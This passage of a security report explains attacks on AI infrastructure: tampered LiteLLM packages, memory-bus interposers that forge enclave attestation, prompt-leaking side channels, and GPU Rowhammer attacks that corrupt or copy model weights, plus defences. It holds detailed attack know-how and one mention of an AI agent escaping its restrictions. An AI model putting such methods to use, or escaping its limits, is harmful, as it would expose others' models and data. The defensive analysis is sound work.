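| Check | March 2026 | October 2026 |
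|---|---|---|
| Signature from LiteLLM | Would have caught it if LiteLLM had signed its packages and kept the signing key out of the shared environment | Passed, because the official pipeline signed the release |
| Build record that names the official source | Would have caught it, because LiteLLM's pipeline never built the packages | Would have caught it, because the record named the look-alike repository |
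| Comparison with the public source code | Would have caught it | Would have caught it |
| Staying on a fixed, known version | Protected users who did so | Protected users who did so |

The October case shows the limit of signing most clearly. Keyless signing leaves no stored key to steal, but this attacker didn't need to steal one, and a hijacked pipeline could probably have obtained a keyless signature too. The build record was more useful, but only to software that compared the whole name exactly, since a person could easily overlook a difference of one hyphen.

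Comparing each package with its public source would have exposed both attacks. In March LiteLLM checked the contents of its older releases, from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, against the corresponding source code. Most users won't do this for every library they install, so package indexes or security firms would have to do it for them. Until then, waiting a few days before upgrading is an easy precaution, and Dholakia and Jaff list it among their own plans. It relies on somebody else finding the malware first, as a researcher did in March after installing the package and finding it causing serious problems on his machine.

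Using fewer dependencies also helps. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including Mistral AI's official Python library. The attack did not affect LiteLLM because it contacts Mistral's service directly and had never installed the library.

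## Attacks that break enclaves and forge attestation

Forging an attestation report can be a more direct attack than planting a tampered software package, which steals whatever it finds on the servers that install it. A key service that accepts the forged report releases the model's decryption key. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed a way to forge reports with less than $1,000 of equipment.

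### How a tap on the memory bus exposed a signing key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its motherboard slot. This let them record traffic on the memory bus, the wires between the memory and the processor. They captured the electrical signals with an outdated, second-hand logic analyser. Such attacks had seemed expensive until then. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) quoted $170,000 for one suitable analyser, although they also found others for rent from $6,500 a month.

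The researchers saw only ciphertext. But Intel's server memory encryption, like AMD's, is deterministic, so it repeats the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Suppose a program processes the secret number 1213 one digit at a time, and for each digit writes one of four possible values to the same address. The codes below are invented.

| Digit | Ciphertext with deterministic encryption | Ciphertext if each write also used a fresh counter |
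|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1 | 5A |
| 2 | 09 | C3 |
| 1 | E1 | 18 |
| 3 | B4 | 9F |

From the middle column, an eavesdropper can tell that the first and third digits are equal without decrypting anything. An eavesdropper who has also watched the program write all four values to that address in a known order can read the whole number. The eavesdropper can learn nothing from the right-hand column.

Signing software processes a one-time secret number a few bits at a time, fetching one entry from a small table for each group of bits. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts and matched each fetched entry to it, which gave them the secret number. Anyone with that number and the finished signature can calculate the private key with simple arithmetic.

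The researchers used this attack on the Intel enclave that certifies a server's report-signing keys, on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend. They needed to observe only one signing operation. The server was fully patched, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate". The researchers also needed control of its operating system, partly to steer the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could watch. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

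On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the same equipment extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The attack worked even though OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key is and the machine had ciphertext hiding switched on. The researchers concluded that these features do not stop a bus tap (The Hacker News, 2025). Ciphertext hiding protects only against the hypervisor.

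The dictionary technique is poorly suited to stealing model weights. Intel describes it as a technique for low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values. The cipher works on 16-byte blocks, and a block of weights has far too many possible values to list. An attacker who wants the weights would try to obtain a key instead.

### Forged reports and a borrowed GPU

With the certified Intel key, the researchers could sign a report with any contents, on any computer, with no enclave running. To get the data key from a key service that guards a model, a forger would copy the approved measurement into a report, add the service's nonce and the forger's own public key, and sign it. Every check on the processor's report would pass, and the service would encrypt the data key to the forger's public key. As with AMD's keys, an attacker could get the signing key from a machine bought for the purpose.

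A service that also checks the GPU needs a second attestation report. Chuang and colleagues used one from a different computer, which worked because the report wasn't tied to a particular virtual machine. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a tool for hosting code notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, both without enclave protection.

The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. They took a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key for the whole network, so better protection for the attestation key would not have been enough. A similar attack might recover the temporary private key that an inference enclave creates to receive a model's data key.

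When the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

### From listening to tampering

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that many of the same researchers had published a few weeks earlier. WireTap intercepted traffic to DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, and extracted the SGX attestation key from a machine that Intel still fully trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). The extraction took up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media.

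A Belgian and British team published Battering RAM at about the same time. Its interposer, which KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros, changes addresses on the bus so that two of them point to the same place in memory. An attacker can then read and write memory that SGX should protect. Keysight (2025) notes that neither attack relied on a software bug.

Intel described both attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4, so owners of newer servers could reasonably have ignored them until TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as the processors in the new research.

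DDR5 also redesigned the commands on the memory bus, which blocks the address trick behind Battering RAM. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) gets around this with an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write command and hides the error from the processor, which later reads the old data as if it were current. Server memory encryption has no freshness check, so the old ciphertext still decrypts correctly.

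| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Listens | Up to about $1,000 | Took an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Read and wrote SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Listens | Under $1,000 | Took the Intel key behind SGX and TDX reports, and a signing key from an SEV-SNP machine |
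| DDRop | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 in parts | Read a TDX machine's memory and forged a TDX measurement |

DDRop did the most damage on Intel TDX. When the TDX module sets up part of the map of private memory, it first writes empty entries. If those writes never reach memory, whatever the attacker left there beforehand becomes that part of the map, and the attacker's own virtual machine can reach any physical address.

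The researchers used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in plaintext and restore the original data. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of setting the debug bit. They also overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. The TDX module then signed a genuine report containing the false measurement, so this forgery needs no stolen key. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

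### Attacks that need only the host's software

Intel and AMD promise protection from an operator who controls all the software on the host. For SEV-SNP, that includes an operator who pauses or copies the virtual machine or controls its devices, as Asad and colleagues point out. Several attacks in 2025 and 2026 broke SEV-SNP using only these powers.

Attacks repeatedly target the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. The AMD Secure Processor fills in the table while SEV-SNP starts, and its writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD chip. Motherboard firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted, sets some of the fabric's routing rules.

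*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that AMD had locked the rules for main memory but left those for devices open, and that the device rules took precedence. Malicious firmware could therefore divert the Secure Processor's writes, so that SEV-SNP started normally but with a corrupted table that no longer kept the hypervisor out. The researchers could read and write a victim's memory, turn on debug mode while the victim was running, and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD learned of it in August 2025 and has since issued a fix.

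In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich that included some of the same researchers published Mior, which attacks the same table in a different way. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team believes the Secure Processor reads back the values it writes to check them. The team therefore redirected the writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which could return the expected values. All 1,000 attempts to read and change a protected machine's memory succeeded on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip, with ciphertext hiding switched on. The team also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software.

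XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes its attack as software-only. The attack needs a device such as a graphics card, but AI servers already contain several. The researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but had no suitable set-up for testing them.

AMD lists updated SEV firmware for Mior, dated 12 August, and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December. A customer can refuse hosts without the update if AMD raises the security version number in the attestation report. That check is unreliable on EPYC Milan, where an attacker can extract the seed used to derive the report-signing keys.

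Mior does not rely on the flaw behind Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not stop it. An earlier attack, RMPocalypse, also corrupted the Reverse Map Table during start-up. All three attacks exploit the period when untrusted software is already running but the chip's protections are not yet complete. They appeared in just over a year, so a fourth would not be surprising. No comparable attacks on Intel have been reported, but this is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues gave up analysing Intel's equivalent check because it is proprietary and undocumented.

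StackWarp, an attack from the German research centre CISPA, corrupts a running program. Every program keeps its current working data in an area of memory called the stack, and the processor tracks its position there with a stack pointer. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an undocumented control bit that lets the host shift this pointer inside a protected virtual machine from a hyperthread, a second stream of instructions on the same processor core. The researchers recovered a private key from one faulty signature and ran their own code in the victim's kernel, without reading any encrypted memory. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released microcode updates in July and October 2025. CISPA also advises operators to consider turning off hyperthreading for sensitive virtual machines.

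### Prompts and weights

Other attacks leave the enclave's protections intact and use a side channel, which is information that leaks through timing or access patterns instead of the intended output. TDXRay recovers users' prompts from an unmodified TDX virtual machine, according to *OTRO* (2026). Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of the text in a table, so the entries it reads depend on what the user wrote. A hostile host can't read the entries, but it can detect which 64-byte lines of memory the tokenizer touches. Once the attacker has located the table, they can reconstruct the prompt from the sequence of lines, with over 90 percent similarity to the original across several families of models.

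AMD says *TDXRay* (2026) reveals no new vulnerabilities in its products and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Ordinary tokenizers make such accesses for every word, so an operator of a private chat service would have to replace the tokenizer with one that hides its lookups.

No attack described here extracted a complete model from a confidential virtual machine. Fabricked, Mior and DDRop could probably do it, because they can read the private memory that the weights pass through on their way to the GPU.

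Researchers have recovered weights from designs that put only part of the computation in an enclave. The enclave disguises the weights, then saves time by handing most of the computation to an ordinary GPU. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked systems that disguise the weights with a fixed set of precomputed secret values. Reusing these values saves time but lets an attacker work them out. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and the paper shows that it scales to models with 405 billion parameters. A firmware update would not help, because the chip worked as designed. The designers would have to stop reusing the secrets.

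### Who has to guard the server

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are "out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel takes the same position, citing a document it published in 2021. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Both companies rely on the operator to guard the hardware.

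The researchers reply that customers buy these products because they don't trust the operator. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes enclaves as a way to reduce how much users have to trust remote servers, and lists training proprietary AI models among their uses. It also points to blockchain networks that let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation report. Whether the vendors or the researchers have the better argument depends on where the server is.

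The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is mostly reasonable at a large cloud provider, which controls access to its buildings. An attacker would need control of the host's software as well as a few minutes at the machine. The exclusion matters little to the many customers who worry mainly about hackers and other tenants, but it matters a good deal to a customer who fears the provider itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery and orders from law enforcement as routes to physical access. Physical security at the data center also can't stop a forged attestation report. An intruder who has taken over a hypervisor remotely could present a report signed with a key extracted from a machine at home, and the key service would accept it unless it checked which chip had signed.

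At a small hosting company, the person who administers the software may also hold the key to the server room. Relying on that person for physical security means trusting a potential attacker. The customer may not know who the operator is, and the attestation report won't help because it doesn't identify the building.

When a server is on site, the customer operates it. A hospital that runs a vendor's diagnostic model on its own server gains nothing by attacking the enclave to get its own records, so only the vendor is at risk. The vendor should assume that a determined customer could extract the model's weights, and should rely on a contract or send a less valuable model.

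### What would help

The most thorough remedy is to encrypt the same data differently each time and to detect old or altered data. Early versions of SGX did much of this. The processor kept a version number for each block of memory and organised the numbers in a tree, with the top stored inside the chip. Old data failed the check because its version number was out of date.

The tree takes up memory and slows the processor. Lee and colleagues found that processors of the time could protect at most 93.5 megabytes. If each entry in the tree covered eight below it, and each block of data were 64 bytes, protecting that much memory would need seven levels. A terabyte would need twelve, and checking them would add memory traffic. Server chips dropped the scheme to support large virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors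 through a microcode update, so this remedy requires new hardware.

Intel's newer Xeons have an optional cryptographic integrity mode that detects some kinds of tampering. Intel says it helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It also blocks DDRop's attack on another customer's virtual machine, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. It doesn't stop TEE.fail, which reads the memory bus without changing anything. Software can add random data to sensitive values before writing them to memory, but The Hacker News reports that this is likely to be expensive.

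Proof of location checks that the server is in a guarded building, leaving the hardware's limits in place. The design by Rezabek and colleagues, which matches a TDX report with a TPM statement certified by the cloud provider, also aims to stop an operator from combining documents from two machines. On a server where the customer runs its own hypervisor, the key that signs the TPM statement works only if the TPM holds the correct measurements of the server's firmware and hypervisor. If the link between the report and the statement fails, the customer is no worse off than with ordinary attestation. The method requires a provider whose certificates customers can trust, so it can help the customers of a small company that rents servers from a large cloud, but not the hospital that keeps a server in its basement.

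A key service can use a list of approved chips to release keys only to processors that the owner believes are in safe places. TDX reports carry an identifier unique to each processor, and Intel certifies each platform's attestation key separately, so an attestation key stolen from an unlisted machine cannot be used to get keys from the service. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates they hold, to show which machines they control. A list suits a company with its own servers, but a cloud customer needs the provider's cooperation. The list fails if someone has already used an interposer to steal a listed chip's attestation key, because the key keeps working after the interposer is removed.

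Both remedies depend on physical guarding, and DDRop has made that harder. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and slowed the memory bus, which an alert operator might notice. DDRop's board runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker works entirely through software. Guards therefore have to control not only entry but also every delivery, repair and memory replacement, and someone has to inspect the memory slots after each one.

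## Isolation between customers on the same machine

Guards can keep intruders away from a server's memory slots, but cloud customers run their own code on the machine. Many AI services run without enclaves, so only ordinary software and hardware isolation separates one tenant's weights and prompts from another's, and anyone who rents a share of the machine can attack that isolation.

### What tenants share

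Containers on the same machine share the kernel, or core, of one operating system. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a serious flaw in any part that a container can reach may expose all the other containers. AI containers also share the GPU driver, which runs inside that kernel.

Virtual machines share only the hypervisor, which exposes far less code to tenants than a shared kernel does. A malicious tenant gains nothing by taking over the kernel of its own virtual machine, because it already controls that kernel.

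Tenants that share a GPU also need to be isolated on the GPU. With time-slicing, their programs take turns on the chip, and with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, they run side by side. Both methods keep all tenants' data in the same memory and separate it with page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical locations. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on server models, divides the cores and memory in hardware. With any of these methods, tenants in containers still share a driver and a kernel.

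GPUs and network cards can read and write the server's main memory without involving the processor. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks each access against a list of the memory that the device may use. Without it, someone who controls the GPU can reach all of the server's memory. The IOMMU checks only the address, so it doesn't stop a device from writing harmful data to a permitted address.

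| Arrangement, from most shared code to least | What an attacker has to get past |
|---|---|
| Containers that share a GPU | A flaw in the kernel, the GPU driver or the container software, or in the GPU's page tables |
| Containers with separate GPU partitions | The same software, but the GPU's memory is divided in hardware |
| Virtual machines that share a GPU | The hypervisor, or the software and hardware that divide the GPU |
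| Virtual machines with a GPU each | The hypervisor and the IOMMU |
| A whole machine for each customer | Nothing on the machine itself, but the provider's management network and firmware remain |

### An escape through the GPU's own software

In July 2025, The Hacker News reported a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a machine's GPUs. The flaw, which Wiz named NVIDIAScape, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The toolkit runs with high privileges on the host while it prepares a container, and the flaw let a malicious container run its own code with those privileges. On a service that runs customers' containers, one customer could have taken over a machine and reached every other customer's models and data on it.

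NVIDIA fixed the toolkit with an update. Adding a GPU to a container adds privileged host software such as this toolkit, and every tenant's isolation then depends on it. People usually worry about other code when they compare containers with virtual machines.

### Flipping bits in a neighbour's model

Rowhammer attacks don't need a software flaw. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in tightly packed rows. Opening one row many times rapidly makes charge leak from the rows beside it, until a bit there changes. The attacker never accesses the victim's data, so page tables don't prevent the change. Memory chips refresh every row many times a second. They also track rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but attackers evade this by opening many decoy rows as well.

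Researchers had known of Rowhammer on ordinary server and laptop memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed it on a separate GPU. The attack targeted the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card that some clouds also rent out. GPU memory responds about four times more slowly than a CPU's, so one thread couldn't open rows fast enough, but running many threads in parallel raised the rate fivefold. With the card's error correction switched off, the attack caused only eight bit flips across the four sections of memory it targeted.

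A single flip was enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with five bits for the exponent, so a typical weight has the value

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where e is the exponent field and m the remaining ten bits. The top bit of e is worth 16, and it is 0 for any weight smaller than 2. Changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and swamps everything it is added to. In five image-recognition models, one such flip cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* gives the worst case as a fall from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

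The attack requires the victim's weights to share a memory bank with the attacker's data, which can happen when a cloud time-slices a GPU. It damages the model but doesn't reveal it.

### From a flipped bit to the whole host

In April 2026 three research groups announced attacks that target the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. A GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. The attacker first gets one of their own page tables placed in a row with a known weak bit. Flipping that bit changes where an entry points. If the entry now points to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and map any part of the GPU's memory, including other tenants' memory.

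In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this on an A6000 to copy a language model's weights and steal secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptographic library. They also changed one branch instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero. Checking the hash of the weights would not have revealed the tampering, because the weights hadn't changed.

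Each page table entry also records whether the data is in the GPU's memory or the server's. By changing that field, the attacker can make the GPU access the server's main memory. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reached the host this way only with the IOMMU off. It also reports more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. GDDRHammer, from another group, needed the IOMMU off too. Its researchers described the result as "complete compromise of the machine", according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Ubuntu systems commonly leave the IOMMU off by default.

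GPUBreach took over the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU still lets the GPU write to a few of the NVIDIA driver's buffers in the server's memory, and the driver used values from those buffers without checking them. One value gives the number of pieces in a message. The driver copies the pieces into a space with room for 16, so a false count of 17 makes it overwrite the memory after that space. From there, the researchers could write to any address in the kernel and gain administrator access. They found dozens of places where the driver failed to check such values.

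### What error correction stops

All these attacks assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC on these cards appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit flips, the GPU corrects it. If two flip, the GPU detects the error but can't repair it, and stops. Three flips can look exactly like one flip somewhere else, in which case the GPU "corrects" a fourth bit and continues with wrong data.

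The early attacks produced so few bit flips that two almost never fell within the same 16 bytes, which made ECC a good defence. However, GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards. ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 percent.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced far more bit flips. Earlier attacks accessed each decoy row about as often as the rows that did the damage. The new attack opens the damaging rows much more often, and it exploits the discovery that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals.

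| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Host takeover |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 18 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Even with ECC and the IOMMU on |

With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as it can in a cloud, an attacker could keep the card out of service nearly a quarter of the time. After 18 hours of hammering, the card reported itself eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy.

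The takeover with ECC on worked in two ways. After a double bit flip, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table in that time. This was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off. After a triple bit flip, the GPU does not detect the error, so the attacker has time for the GPUBreach method, which works with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips took four days, and the attack then gained control of the memory in under two minutes.

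The result with both defences on comes from a single triple error on one A6000. The A5000 looked more vulnerable, because both of the triple flips that the team found with ECC off were on that card. However, the team rented the card from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on, so they could only estimate how it would behave with ECC on.

### Which memory is less exposed

GPUThor caused bit flips on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which all use GDDR6. It caused none on an A30 with HBM2, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, or newer cards from NVIDIA's Ada generation. HBM is the stacked memory that data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use. Memory type doesn't fully explain the results, because the A10 also had no flips, even though it uses GDDR6 and comes from the same generation as the A6000.

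These results are a reason to prefer data-centre GPUs, but they don't show that HBM is immune. Earlier tests with special laboratory equipment flipped bits in HBM2 after opening a row about 20,000 times. The cards that resisted GPUThor may have a built-in defence that a different access pattern could bypass. HBM3 and GDDR7 chips also correct some errors internally, which makes an attack harder, but multi-bit flips have defeated similar correction in server memory.

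### Disagreement over severity

In 2025, NVIDIA advised turning on ECC. After GPUBreach, it told the researchers that it might update its notice. In August 2026 it also advised operators to turn on the IOMMU, review how they share GPUs and use data-centre products where they need more assurance, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host.

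That is too optimistic for the driver versions the researchers attacked, since GPUBreach and GPUThor both got past the IOMMU. The statement would be more accurate if the driver checked everything the GPU writes, as the researchers recommend. NVIDIA can make that change in software, but it can't stop the bit flips that way, and a tenant who controls the GPU's page tables can still read a neighbour's weights without touching the host.

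Google paid the GPUBreach team $600. In *GPUBreach*, heise online compares this with rewards of up to $43,000 for flaws in the Chrome browser and infers that Google doesn't consider the danger very high. The amount may reflect other factors, such as which Google products the attack affects, so it is weak evidence of Google's view.

The GPUThor researchers see a serious threat to shared GPUs. They advise against sharing one GPU between customers who don't trust each other, and recommend treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The error counter is an imperfect alarm, because it largely stops counting after a few thousand errors. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the GPUBreach team knew of no defence for desktop cards without ECC.

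For now, the risk is mostly in clouds that time-slice GDDR6 workstation cards, and the researchers' advice seems right for them. A company that rents whole H100s faces much less risk from these particular attacks.

### Data left behind for the next tenant

When one program finishes and another starts, the second may be able to read data the first left in the GPU's memory. In 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf used this to eavesdrop on another user's conversation with a language model. Their attack, LeftoverLocals, read local memory, a small, fast area inside the GPU where programs keep intermediate results. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm didn't clear this memory between programs. The researchers did not find the problem on NVIDIA GPUs.

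Apple fixed its newest chips, and AMD announced a mode, which an administrator has to turn on, that clears the memory between programs. A machine's safety therefore depends on its GPU model, its updates and the operator's settings, and a tenant usually can't check the settings. Tenants can overwrite their weights and prompts before giving up a GPU, but a program that crashes first can't do this.

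### What stronger separation would have stopped

| Problem | A whole machine for one customer | A virtual machine with its own GPU | Confidential mode with its own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIAScape | The attacker takes over only their own machine | The escape ends in the attacker's own virtual machine | Another customer's memory stays encrypted even if the attacker controls the host |
| Bit flips in another customer's model | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, because customers don't share the GPU |
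| Host takeover through the GPU | The attacker takes over only their own machine | Should end in the attacker's own virtual machine, if the IOMMU is on | Another customer's memory stays encrypted |
| Leftover data | Depends on the provider clearing the GPU | Depends on the provider clearing the GPU | Depends on the GPU clearing its memory when the session ends |

A virtual machine with its own GPU protects well against the host takeover because the GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine. Exploiting the driver errors that GPUBreach used would only give the attacker control of the virtual machine's kernel, which they already control, and the IOMMU would confine the GPU to that machine's memory. A flaw in the hypervisor could still let the attacker escape.

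Confidential mode helps against Rowhammer bit flips mainly because each customer gets a whole GPU. GPUBreach lists the mode's effect on its attack as unknown. The firewall that hides an H100's memory from the host blocks reads and writes, but Rowhammer changes memory without reading or writing it. Confidential mode does protect other customers after an attacker has taken over the host, as long as nobody also breaks the enclave.

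None of these arrangements protects a customer who runs hostile code in their own rented space. A malicious package or an AI agent that has escaped its restrictions shares the GPU with the customer's weights, even on a dedicated machine. This customer needs ECC and the IOMMU turned on, and a separate GPU for code they don't trust. Before the provider hands a dedicated machine to someone else, it has to clear the memory and check the firmware, which the previous tenant could have altered.

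## Models on devices the attacker can hold

Someone who buys a camera with a model inside it can open the case, attach probes, run the model millions of times and keep trying for years without interruption. They can also get several identical cameras and ruin some of them while learning. The seller can't take the camera back to clear and inspect it, as a cloud provider can with a machine between customers.

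Every unit of a product usually contains the same weights, so an attacker who breaks into one unit gets the model. Personal data is more spread out, because each device holds only data from its own user or sensors.

Saini and colleagues explain why developers accept the risk. Companies run models on their own premises to avoid handing confidential data to another firm. Robots and cars need immediate answers, even without a connection. Phones now have accelerators fast enough to run useful models. The likely attacker differs in each case.

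| Device | Who can hold it | What they probably want | Main difficulty for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop | Its owner, a thief, or a competitor who buys one | The owner's data, or the model inside an app | The owner controls the device and may change its operating system |
| Camera, robot or vehicle | A buyer, a thief, or anyone who can reach it | The weights, the device's credentials, or a change in its behaviour | It often stands unattended in a public place |
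| Server on a customer's premises | The customer and its staff | The vendor's weights | The customer holds the key to the room |

### Keys that stay in the device

The simplest protection is to encrypt the model file so that only one device can open it. A typical design works like this:

1. The factory gives each device a secret of its own, either in the main chip's fuses or in a secure element, the small separate chip that holds keys.
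2. The device proves its identity to the maker's server, which encrypts the model's data key for that device alone.
3. The device keeps the encrypted weights in ordinary storage.
4. When an app needs the model, the secure element or protected software checks that the device started correctly and unwraps the data key.
5. The device decrypts the weights into memory and runs the model.

Someone who copies a device's encrypted storage to another device gets nothing usable. A secure element can also limit passcode guesses, which protects the data on a stolen phone, but it is far too small to run a model. Once decrypted, the weights are in main memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can read them. On a phone, that may be the owner.

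Many phones and edge devices therefore also use ARM's TrustZone, which divides the processor's operation into a "normal world" and a "secure world". The ordinary operating system and apps run in the normal world, and the hardware blocks them from the secure world's memory. The secure world has its own small kernel and trusted apps. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) notes that the trusted computing base includes this kernel and the trusted apps, whereas Intel's SGX leaves the kernel out. A flaw in the trusted kernel can therefore expose every secret in the secure world, including a model unrelated to the faulty code. App developers usually need the device maker's consent to install anything in the secure world. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so unless the chip adds encryption, someone who taps the memory bus can read the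 data.

The larger problem is speed. Running the whole model in a processor's enclave avoids the neural accelerator, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at up to 50 times. A phone's accelerator normally takes its work from drivers in the normal world, so using it means putting the weights where those drivers can reach them. Microsoft warns that an unprotected path to the accelerator may let a privileged host read or change decrypted weights, even if the rest of the system is sound. A device maker could assign the accelerator to the secure world, but its driver would then join the trusted computing base. Accelerators with their own enclaves are mostly recent NVIDIA server products, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026).

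### Running only the sensitive layers in the enclave

As a compromise, researchers tried protecting only some of a neural network's layers, since the others might not need it. One early system, DarkneTZ, runs a few sensitive layers in the enclave and the rest outside. An attacker can still observe the inputs and outputs of the protected layers and, as *TBNet* (2024) explains, use them to train substitutes for those layers.

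Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which part of a model to protect, on three image-recognition networks and four datasets. Their attacker downloaded a public model with the same architecture, copied in the weights that the device exposed, and trained the result on the protected model's answers. The attacker was limited to fewer answers than 1 percent of the number of examples in the original training set. The researchers measured how accurate the stolen copy became.

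The table gives the accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories. The last column compares each design with a fully hidden model, averaged over all 12 combinations of network and dataset.

| What the enclave protects | System | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Average, relative to a fully hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 81.6% | 4.28 times |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 70.1% | 3.92 times |
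| The first four layers | Serdab | 78.0% | 4.03 times |
| The largest 1 percent of the weights | Magnitude | 74.8% | 3.91 times |
| A random 20 percent of the layers | SOTER | 79.3% | 3.76 times |
| The small non-linear layers, with the others disguised | ShadowNet | 78.5% | 4.28 times |
| Private additions to a public model | TEESlice | 10.9% | 1.23 times |
| The whole model | None | 15.4% | 1.00 |

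The first five designs protected the model little better than using no enclave. Some also exposed information about the training data. The attacker correctly judged whether a given picture had been in the training set 58 to 70 percent of the time on average against the five designs, compared with 50 percent, or chance, against a fully hidden model.

Protecting more layers helps, but nobody can say in advance how many are enough. Matching the security of a fully hidden AlexNet by protecting its last layers required running all the computation in the enclave for two datasets, but only 39 percent for the other two.

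Earlier designs expose private information because developers train the private model first and split it afterwards, by which time the private data has changed every layer. Zhang and colleagues reversed this order in TEESlice. It leaves a public model unchanged on the accelerator and trains small private additions that never leave the enclave, so the exposed weights contain nothing private. The researchers report that TEESlice needs at least ten times less computation in the enclave than the earlier designs would need for the same security, with no loss of accuracy.

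TEESlice is the soundest of these designs, but the claim that it equals full protection is slightly overstated. With the VGG16 network on the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset, the stolen copy reached 30.9 percent accuracy, about twice the 14.6 percent reached by a copy of a fully hidden model. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

### Disguising the layers outside

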